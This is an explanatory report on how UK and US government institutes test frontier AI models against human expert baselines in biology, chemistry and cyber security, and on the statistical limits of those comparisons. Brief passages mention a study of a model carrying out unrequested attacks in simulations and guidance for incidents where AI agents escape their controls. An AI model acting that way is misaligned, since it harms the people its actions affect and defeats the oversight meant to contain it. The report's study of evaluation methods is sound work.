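# How governments measure frontier AI against human experts in biology, chemistry and cyber security

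## Which government bodies test frontier AI and what they publish

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since late 2023, a few governments have employed scientists to test these models, often before public release, for skills that bear on national security. They focus particularly on biology, chemistry and cyber security, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender can also help someone who means harm. The testers have a model answer questions, write laboratory instructions or attack a simulated computer network. In many of these tests, they also give the same work to qualified people and compare the model's results with the human scores or times, known as the expert baseline.

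The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have produced most of the public results. The claim that models now surpass human experts comes mainly from UK AISI. The US centre's reports mostly compare models with other models, and they appear to have stopped after the summer of 2026.

### Two institutes, five names

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the two signed an agreement to test models jointly and to share research and model access, according to UK AISI's index of its posts. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation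 (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, so the "SI systems" in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* are AI systems.

The American centre is much smaller than its British counterpart. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November 2026, Garance Burke puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news outlet Transformer, includes a federal loan in its estimate of about $15 million for 2026, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly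 $80 million to $90 million.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left within a week of taking the job in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has filled in since. The centre's careers page describes six teams, including Chem/Bio, Cyber and Frontier Assessment, but none of them is hiring.

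### How the testers get hold of a model

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American centre since the Biden years. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also reported more than 40 evaluations to date, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so the figure may not equal the number of models tested.

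UK AISI also tests models before and after deployment and shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen their protections, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Before a launch, testers may receive an early version that the developer can still change. In November 2025, for instance, UK AISI published findings on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

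The version under test also often lacks its safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because a tester can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model, reports results for American comparison models run with their safeguards off and notes that the public versions have them on. A government score therefore usually describes what a model can do, which can be much more than an ordinary user will get from it.

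The gap is narrower for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI warned in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however robust these looked in testing.

Some of the American work is deliberately kept secret. The agreements of May 2026 provide for testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. Secrecy makes sense for tests that touch on weapons, but it means that the public record is not a full account of what the government knows.

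### What the testers can and cannot compel

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change that. Citing Politico and the Telegraph, it also reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. Its access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government.

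CAISI cannot compel anyone either. Transformer noted in July that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 widened federal testing on a voluntary basis. It asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists the officials the order put in charge of a classified benchmarking process: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Defense acting through the National Security Agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the federal cyber security agency, CISA. The list does not include CAISI. By early August the White House had drawn up a framework for the tests but had not made its contents public, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model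 Oversight*.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access, and it lifted the controls at the end of that month. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the government imposed the controls, but according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may demand access through the model's programming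 interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

However, the Act does not require companies to wait for a government test before they release a model, and it leaves routine testing of the most capable models to the companies themselves. It also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, so the public may not see the results of the Commission's tests.

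Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In 2024 the US launched an international network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its published work deals mainly with how to test AI, and includes a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025 and a list of best practices and open questions that it developed further in Seoul in July 2026.

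### What comes out

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had assessed the cyber, chemical and biological capabilities of five unnamed models, their ability to act as agents, and how well their safeguards held.

UK AISI does name the model when a report covers only one. In 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in September a study of how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations. Developers publish other findings. Transformer observed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

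The two governments have also published joint reports. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and reported on the first in November 2024 and the second a month later. On 23 July 2026 they published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after the model's release, and labelled the assessment preliminary.

CAISI's own model reports focus instead on Chinese frontier models, in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to publish such evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) and the GLM-5.2 assessment followed. Lutnick responded to the first report by saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but these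 few reports are a small and unrepresentative sample of more than 40 evaluations, and they contain little about how the best American models compare with human experts.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, is the main document comparing frontier AI with human experts. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems and focuses on large language models, both open and closed, released between 2022 and October 2025. The milestones it reports include models outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended science questions and one model completing cyber tasks at what UK AISI calls expert level.

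The institute wanted to show general trends and said it did not intend to compare particular models or developers, so it pooled its results and left the models unnamed. As a result, readers of the charts cannot tell whether the top model in biology is also the top model in cyber security, or check a score against what the developer published about the same model.

UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This seems reasonable, since a detailed test of dangerous laboratory knowledge could itself help someone cause harm. But it means outsiders cannot repeat the tests and must largely trust UK AISI about how difficult the withheld tasks are.

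Many of the charts use a "best-so-far" line, which shows the highest score achieved by any model released up to a given date. If three models come out in turn and score 30, 45 and 38, the line starts at 30, rises to 45 and stays there, because it can never fall. The line is a fair picture of the most that AI could do at a given time, which a security official would want to know, but it is a poor guide to the typical model.

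Picking the highest of many scores also slightly favours lucky runs. UK AISI reduces this by repeating each task ten times per model, unless a caption states otherwise, and adds error bars where they apply. But it worries that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is less precise than the UK AISI report it summarises in at least one place. The report describes expert-level cyber tasks as typically requiring *over* ten years of experience, while the press release says *up to* ten years. The press release does state that the findings come from controlled tests and do not predict the future or assess current real-world risk.

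The same release described the report as "becoming a regular publication", without saying how often. As of 25 November 2026, more than eleven months later, UK AISI's index of posts listed no second edition. The institute has instead published newer figures piecemeal, mostly on cyber security. In May 2026, for example, it updated its estimate of how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. Only two of the posts listed for 2026 have titles about biology or chemistry, and both concern specialised biological models and tools. The public evidence comparing general-purpose models with PhD-level biologists is therefore becoming outdated faster than the evidence on hacking.

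### The halt in American publication

The US government began cutting back what it publishes about AI testing in May 2026, when the Commerce Department took down its announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within a week of posting it. Reuters reported the removal in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the new executive order took effect. The same people said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. The Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

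Yet the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made exceptions. It is unclear from press accounts which happened. NIST last updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and no later CAISI or CAISSI assessment of a named model seems to have appeared.

Burke reported for AP in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". She did not say when it stopped, but reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly ceased. Citing two former officials, she also reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the staff's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being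 closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

AP's wording is too broad if it covers everything the centre produces. On 16 October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Later that month the company Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* says that Scale reported the results for about 30 models, so they are not a government assessment. On 24 November CAISSI published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that people get from an AI system. The public can comment until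 22 February 2027.

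## What an expert baseline is and what it means to surpass one

UK AISI has a biology test of more than 280 questions, which a model must answer in its own words. Qualified people who took the test scored 38% on average. That 38% is the expert baseline, and a model surpasses it with any higher average score.

A claim that a model has surpassed experts is therefore a claim about the average of one group of people on one set of questions, under conditions that the evaluators chose. It doesn't mean that the model beat everyone in the group, or that it could do their jobs. Evaluators make a series of decisions on the way to a baseline, and each can push the number up or down. (UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience or time a person would need, so most of what follows applies to biology and chemistry.)

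### Who counts as an expert

UK AISI's headlines refer to "PhD-level experts", but its chart captions use the broader phrase "PhD holders or equivalent professionals" and give four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. The test covers laboratory techniques and experiment design as well as general knowledge. Someone with that policy background may know a lot about which pathogens worry governments but very little about why a laboratory procedure failed.

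UK AISI gives no breakdown of the group, so outsiders can't tell how much its makeup affects the baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that the PhD holders averaged 42% and the policy professionals 22%. If one person in five came from policy, the baseline would be 38%. Excluding them would raise it to 42% and make every model look a little less impressive.

Other evaluators set stricter conditions. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested how well models use protein design software and compared them with 11 researchers. Each researcher had a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience, and could work in Unix or Linux and in Python. Hands-on experience with this kind of tool was preferred but not required, and only seven of the 11 had it.

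For the expert baseline in *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) looked for people with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python. These experts averaged only 33%, 22% and 20% on the three computer-based biology tasks. Some of their mistakes were in biology and others were in programming. It's fair for the baseline to measure both skills together, since the tasks need both, but a reader who hears that models beat expert biologists may not realise that some of the biologists lost marks for their code.

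### Recruitment and the sharing out of questions

Evaluators can't choose experts at random, so they recruit people who are available, can prove their qualifications and will sit a long test for the fee on offer. This probably under-represents the most sought-after specialists, which would lower baselines. Some evaluators still try to recruit leading specialists. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, used 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

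Evaluators must also decide which experts answer which questions. In its first published tests, UK AISI (2024) had two experts answer each basic biology question and three answer each question on advanced chemistry and on automating biology. In advanced biology, 11 people each answered a subset of the questions. The charts gave separate counts for the questions put to models and those put to people. Where the two sets differ, the baseline depends partly on whether the people happened to get the harder questions.

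The sharing out matters most because experts are narrow. A doctorate in virology doesn't make someone an expert on laboratory robots. *SciPredict* (2026), a test in which models and people predict the results of experiments, deals with this directly: *SciPredict* (2026) matched each person's field to the topic of the questions, so that a low score would reflect the limits of expertise and not a mismatch. (About a quarter of its group had no doctorate, so the matching may have mattered more than the degree.)

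A hypothetical test shows how large the effect can be. It has equal numbers of questions on virology, genetic engineering and laboratory automation, and one specialist from each field takes it. Each specialist gets 70% right in their own field and 20% in the other two. If all three answer every question, each scores about 37%, which is close to UK AISI's actual biology baseline. If each answers only the questions in their own field, the baseline is 70%. A model that scores 61% is far above the first baseline but below the second.

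The 70% is also roughly what the three would score as a team if they passed each question to the right colleague. Teams do most serious laboratory work, and a model with broad knowledge may outscore every member of a team but not the team as a whole. UK AISI drew its baseline from PhD holders in "relevant" topics, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not explain how closely it matched people to questions. The result is best read as a comparison with individual experts who may have been answering partly outside their speciality.

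### Time, tools and pay

People do better when they have more time and can look things up. In the 2024 tests, UK AISI allowed its experts web search and up to an hour per question, which is generous for an answer of a few paragraphs. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of the institute's methods, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access might represent an upper bound on what humans can do. Novices with little time would be closer to an ordinary user without AI. Both are legitimate baselines, but beating the novices is much weaker evidence of a model's ability.

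Time limits may have held people back in other tests. Liu and colleagues allowed five hours per task and collected 175 hours of work. They analysed 34 submissions and excluded two as incomplete. That is roughly five hours per submission, so many people seem to have worked up to the limit, and some might have scored higher with more time. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* set limits of one, four and two hours for its three tasks on the advice of in-house experts, and asked participants afterwards how much time pressure they had felt. Such limits hardly affect a model that works through the same material in minutes.

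*TasteVal* does the most to give people a fair chance. It paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before seeing the task. This removes one of the model's advantages, since a model has, in effect, already read much of the literature. People and models then had the same computing budget and time limit, and the same AI system wrote the code for both. The comparison therefore mainly measures how well they choose experiments, and depends little on typing speed or programming skill.

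*SciPredict* had its experts answer every question twice, the second time with background material on the task. This gives two baselines for the same group, so a reader can see how much of any gap comes from missing information.

The three other 2026 tests barred experts from using AI, at least for the parts under test, and two describe how they enforced the ban. Liu and colleagues took screenshots through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared participants' submissions with model answers. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* had participants install browser extensions that blocked AI-generated search results. Without such checks, participants could secretly consult a model, which could move the baseline towards that model's score. But many experts now use AI in their work, and a comparison with experts who are barred from using it can't show whether a model alone beats an expert who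 has that model's help.

Payment schemes can also discourage effort. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tried paying a base rate per answer with a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard to earn the bonus, some people typed a short wrong answer and moved on. This lowered effort on the same questions where a model would later look superhuman. They found that it helped to work with people the institute already knew, and before large experiments they now ask colleagues to look for ways to cheat the payment scheme. Liu and colleagues paid a flat $200 per finished task, or about $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours. A flat fee removes the incentive to rush through hard questions to collect the base rate, but it gives people no financial reason to do more than finish.

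### Grading and averaging

An LLM judge, a language model that grades free-text answers, marks most of UK AISI's question tests. It must grade answers from people and models by the same standard for the comparison between them to be fair. The example instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published attribute every answer to "a scientist", so they don't reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. They also compare how often the judge and human graders mark answers as correct, separately for people and models, and had not found that the judge was biased towards its own writing.

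Marking models and experts by the same rules can still favour one group. A marking guide may require two points out of five. A model will readily write 400 words and mention four of them, while a busy chemist may make one good point and stop. In the 2024 tests, the judge rarely passed an answer that human graders considered wrong (less than 1% of the time), but it often disagreed with them about which answers were *partly* correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.52 between the judge and the humans and 0.8 among the humans. Scores are therefore less reliable for any group that writes many partly correct answers. UK AISI has since improved the judge.

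How blank answers are counted also affects the score. Someone who attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 38 right scores 38% on the whole test but 63% on the questions they attempted. Experts are often trained to admit what they don't know, while models tend to answer anyway. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen look at both percentages for models, and having both for experts would be useful too.

Small choices made before scoring also affect the baseline. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors in people's code, such as wrong indentation, and left out the two incomplete submissions. Both steps probably made the baseline higher than stricter marking would have. A higher baseline is harder for models to beat, so the finding that they beat it is more credible.

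The last decision is how to turn many scores into one. UK AISI uses an average. Liu and colleagues report averages too, but their headline claim is that every model they tested beat the *median* expert, the person in the middle of the ranking. On hard tasks these can be far apart. If five of nine people score nothing and the other four average 45%, the mean is 20% and the median is zero, so a model could beat the median expert by getting almost anything right. (These scores are invented, but 20% was the real average of nine people on one of the tasks.)

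*TasteVal* instead uses the best human attempt at each task, with at least two people trying each one. This baseline is much harder to surpass than an average, because the best attempt reflects luck as well as skill. If two people are equally good and scores follow a bell curve, the better of their two attempts will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above their mean. With three people, the figure is about 0.85. "Beats human experts" would be true of a model that surpassed either kind of baseline.

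### The arithmetic of a relative score

UK AISI usually reports its biology and chemistry results relative to the experts. On the biology questions, models were at −0.4 in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025, with the expert baseline at zero. The most natural reading is

relative score = (model's score − experts' score) ÷ experts' score.

The model's score rose from −0.4 to +0.6 relative to the expert baseline of 38%. This means it went from answering about 23% of questions correctly (38% × 0.6) to about 61% (38% × 1.6).

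UK AISI doesn't state this formula in its captions or its appendix on method, but the charts in the PDF edition support it. They show the experts at 1.0 on a scale that starts at zero, and the +0.6 in the text appears as 1.6, which is what you get by dividing the model's score by the experts'. The figures can't be simple differences in percentage points, because a score 40 points below a baseline of 38% would be negative.

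The chart of laboratory protocols at the front of the same document seems to use a different method. It puts experts at zero on a scale from −4 to 6. The formula used for the biology questions divides by the experts' score and can't give a value below −1, so the chart probably shows points above or below the experts on UK AISI's ten-point marking scale. A reader who applied the biology formula to the chart would take +2 to mean three times the experts' score.

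Even where the formula is the same, the percentages are hard to compare across tests. No model can score more than 100%, so the largest possible gain depends on how well the experts did. The table shows this limit for the baselines UK AISI has published, and its last two columns show what "50% better than experts" would mean on each test.

| Expert baseline | UK AISI test | Largest possible gain | Model's score if 50% better | Share of the experts' lost marks that the gain recovers |
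|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Biology questions; chemistry troubleshooting | 163% | 57% | 31% |
| 42% | Troubleshooting from images, task A | 138% | 63% | 36% |
| 44% | Biology troubleshooting | 127% | 66% | 39% |
| 48% | Chemistry questions; troubleshooting from images, task B | 108% | 72% | 46% |
| 64% | Troubleshooting from images, task C | 56% | 96% | 89% |

A model that scores 50% better than the experts still misses more than two-fifths of the marks on the biology questions, but is close to perfect on task C. No model can ever score 60% better than the experts on task C, because that would require more than full marks. When models are described in a summary as 60% better than experts at one thing and 90% better at another, the difference may have as much to do with how hard each test was for people as with what the models can do.

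A relative score also magnifies any doubt about the baseline. Under its chart, UK AISI gives a biology baseline of 38%, but in the text it puts PhD holders at "approximately 40-50%". In a blog post on the headline results, it applies that range to biology PhD holders in particular. The range may just be a loose rounding of the baselines for the two subjects, 38% and 48%. Still, a model that scores 61% is 60% better than experts who score 38%, 52% better than experts who score 40%, and only 22% better than experts who score 50%. Raw scores are much less sensitive to the baseline, and publishing them next to the relative ones would avoid most of this problem.

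### The uncertainty in the human number

UK AISI calculates the standard error of a model's score by finding the model's success rate on each question over ten attempts, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of questions. With 280 questions and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √280, or about 0.024. A score of 61% would then have a 95% range of about 56% to 66%. If the baseline were known exactly, the relative score would be between about +0.5 and +0.7.

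The baseline is an estimate, because a different group of experts would have scored differently. Its uncertainty depends on the number of experts and how much their scores varied. UK AISI's report gives neither figure, and its notes on standard errors cover only the models.

Suppose that three experts answered everything, as may have happened in parts of the 2024 tests, and that such experts typically differ from one another by ten percentage points. The standard error of their average is 10 ÷ √3, or about 5.8 points. To find the error of a ratio, one combines the two errors as fractions of their own scores:

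√((0.024 ÷ 0.61)² + (0.058 ÷ 0.38)²) ≈ 0.16

Multiplying this by the ratio of 1.6 gives a standard error of about 0.25, so the model's relative score could plausibly be anywhere from +0.1 to +1.1. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only three experts. With 30, the range would shrink to about +0.4 to +0.8, while asking the model a thousand more questions would hardly narrow it. If anything, the first range is too narrow, because three people are too few to show how much experts vary.

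Published figures suggest that this worry is reasonable. Liu and colleagues give the average of 12 people on one of their tasks as 0.33 ± 0.12, and they deserve credit for reporting the uncertainty. If the ± is a standard error, the true average for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 57%.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend that evaluators plan for this with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a gap of a given size. Assuming the model's score is exact and experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly eight experts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point lead, but a 10-point lead takes about 31. Small groups can therefore show that a model is far ahead of the average expert, but they can't reliably detect a narrow lead.

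By this reasoning, UK AISI's claim that the best models beat the average expert in biology is fairly reliable, because the gap is about 23 points. Its claim that they do so by 60% is much less reliable. The date on which models first overtook experts, which UK AISI reports to the quarter, is the least reliable, because the gap was by definition close to zero then.

### What evaluators should disclose

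Wei and colleagues (2025) argued in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* that researchers often claim "super-human" performance based on human baselines that are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the claim. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. They applied it to 115 existing baselines and found shortcomings in the usual methods.

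McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cite that work for the complaint that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Their own requirements for a human baseline are short:

- Describe the people and how the evaluators recruited them.
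- Give statistics on the people's performance, and explain how their test differed from the model's.
- Describe how the evaluators drew out the people's best performance.

An evaluator who has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer some other point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly made baseline would satisfy it if fully described.

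*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covered the whole standard, not just baselines, and the developers wrote their reports before the standard came out.

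UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* isn't a model report either, so it may be unfair to hold it to the same list, which it partly meets. It describes the experts' qualifications, gives their average scores and links to UK AISI's methods for more detail. It leaves out the number of experts and the spread of their scores. UK AISI has good reason to keep dangerous questions secret, but it's hard to see how disclosing the number of experts would help a terrorist.

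Some of the 2026 tests are published with more detail about their human baselines. Liu and colleagues list "precisely specified human baselines" among seven principles for such tests, and they publish the number of people, their qualifications, the time limit, the fee and the margin of error. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* also breaks down its results by level of qualification, which would be useful to know for UK AISI's biosecurity policy professionals.

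### Why an imperfect baseline is still useful

Evaluators should still publish the human comparison, because a raw score on a private test means almost nothing by itself. Most people told only that a model got 61% on UK AISI's biology questions would think the result was mediocre. Once they know that people with doctorates or similar experience got 38%, they can see that the test is hard and that the model did well. They would reach the same conclusion if the baseline were 33% or 45%.

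A rough baseline is enough for this purpose, but it causes problems when used for finer comparisons, such as ranking two subjects or identifying the month in which AI models overtook biologists.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it very helpful when they and the people who would use a result agreed in detail on which humans to compare a model against. Everyone then knew whether it would be alarming for the model to beat those humans. They add that a baseline is sometimes not enough. Even if a model writes instructions as good as an expert's, someone still has to find out whether those instructions help a person do the task.

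## Question tests in biology and chemistry

UK AISI's claim that AI has overtaken PhD-level scientists rests largely on its private set of biology questions and a similarly sized set of chemistry questions. Both sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge of the subject. By 2025 the best models scored about 61% in biology, compared with 38% for the experts. The models did less well relative to experts in chemistry, where the experts averaged 48%.

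### How the questions work

UK AISI prefers free-text answers over multiple choice because people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and because a model can sometimes find the right option just by ruling out the others. But someone has to decide what counts as a good free-text answer, so each question comes with a marking guide for correct, partially correct and incorrect answers.

In a made-up example, a student runs DNA samples through a gel, sees no bands, even for the reference sample, and asks for two likely causes. The guide might list five, such as a forgotten dye or a power supply connected the wrong way round. An answer that gives two of the five is correct, and an answer that gives one is partially correct. An answer that blames the student's own samples is incorrect, because a fault in those wouldn't explain the reference sample's missing bands.

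Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that question writers often end up writing exam questions when they should be imitating a real user. Some questions in UK AISI's 2024 tests were written as if by a novice and contained a misconception that a good answer had to correct. Others were written as if by an expert, with a niche topic or a lot of jargon. The institute typically has people or AI systems attempt the questions in two or three rounds, and revises the questions and marking guides as it goes.

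The evaluators also look for the prompts and settings that help each model perform best, using separate questions to avoid tuning the model to the test. The experts in 2024 knew the format in advance, but UK AISI doesn't describe any comparable effort to coach them.

### From below the experts to well above them

In April 2024, UK AISI tested publicly available models, which it identified only by colour when it published the results in May. The tests had more than 600 questions in four groups: basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and how to automate biology with robots or outsource it to other laboratories.

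Most of the models did about as well as the experts. According to UK AISI, the Green model did slightly worse, and the Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts or the other models. Results also varied by topic. The Purple model beat the experts at coming up with ideas in advanced biology, where it combined very specific knowledge with some creativity. But models sometimes used functions that don't exist when writing code for laboratory robots.

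The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period, starting in 2022, when models still scored well below the biology experts. UK AISI reports that a model first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024.

One account says the models did about as well as the biologists, and the other says they did better. The questions may have changed between the two. The dates are also inexact. The charts place each model at its original release date, but UK AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025, so the score shown for a model from early 2024 may partly reflect a later update. It's safer to say that models caught up with the biologists sometime in 2024 than to name a month.

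UK AISI gives no score for chemistry in its text and says only that performance was "quickly catching up". It isn't clear whether this means with the experts or with the results in biology, although the report's list of milestones includes models outperforming experts in both subjects.

Some of the gap between the subjects may reflect the chemists' higher baseline. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% better than the biologists but 27% better than the chemists.

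### Troubleshooting in words and pictures

Some questions in each set are about experiments that have gone wrong. UK AISI reports these separately, and they are probably the closest to the help an inexperienced person would need. Experts averaged 44% on troubleshooting in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model UK AISI tested could. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than an expert baseline that UK AISI gives as 44%, the biology figure, so they got just under 84%.

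This result is more impressive than the 60% lead on the full biology set. The lead is about 40 percentage points, compared with 23 on the full set, and the experts found these questions a little easier than the rest.

The chemists scored ten points lower on troubleshooting than on the chemistry set as a whole, which is surprising given their laboratory experience. Perhaps chemists know what goes wrong with the reactions they run every week but may know little about other chemists' reactions, while a model has been trained on text about all of them. If so, the low baseline reflects how specialised chemists are more than how hard the problems would be for a chemist who works with the reactions in question.

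UK AISI also has an image-based troubleshooting test. It simulates a novice who gets stuck while following a laboratory protocol and sends a picture with a question. The novice might need help identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading test equipment. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the test's three tasks, but UK AISI doesn't say what the tasks are. Each model attempted each task 20 times instead of the usual ten.

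Until recently, the models' advice on images was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, about a year after doing so in text. UK AISI doesn't state in its text how large the lead was or whether it extended to all three tasks.

### Whether the LLM judge is fair

UK AISI checks its LLM judge by having experts, typically with PhDs in the subject, mark some of the same answers. It generally repeats the check when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. It usually uses 50 of the new model's answers to each question set.

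The institute looks at reliability and bias. It measures reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The measure can give more weight to a disagreement between "correct" and "incorrect" than to one between "correct" and "partially correct". Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets, which means the graders disagree 10% to 25% as much as they would by chance.

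Bias matters more when the aim is to compare models with people. If a judge wrongly fails one correct answer in ten, whoever wrote it, both scores fall by the same proportion and the relative score doesn't change. But if the judge gives models five points too many and experts five too few, the true scores behind UK AISI's 61% for models and 38% for experts would be 56% and 43%. The models' relative lead in biology would then be 30%, half of what UK AISI reported. The two biases would have to add up to 23 points to eliminate the lead.

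*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from UK AISI, cites studies in which LLM judges favoured their own answers, machine-written text over human text, and long answers regardless of quality. All three biases could put an expert who types three good sentences at a disadvantage.

They propose to measure such biases with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a mark. For a comparison between people and models, a simplified version would be

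mark = β₀ + β₁·grader + β₂·author + β₃·(grader × author).

"Grader" records whether a human or an LLM marked the answer, and "author" records whether a human or a model wrote it. β₁ measures how strictly the LLM judge marks in general, and β₂ measures how much better the models' answers are than the humans'. β₃ measures whether the judge favours models' answers more than a human grader would. If β₃ is zero, the comparison between models and humans is fair even if the judge marks strictly. The researchers can add answer length as another factor to check whether the judge is simply giving longer answers higher marks.

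Dubois and colleagues use simulated data for all their examples, so the paper shows how to find a bias but not how biased UK AISI's own judge is. The best public evidence on that is still Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's statement that they found no sign of the judge favouring its own answers.

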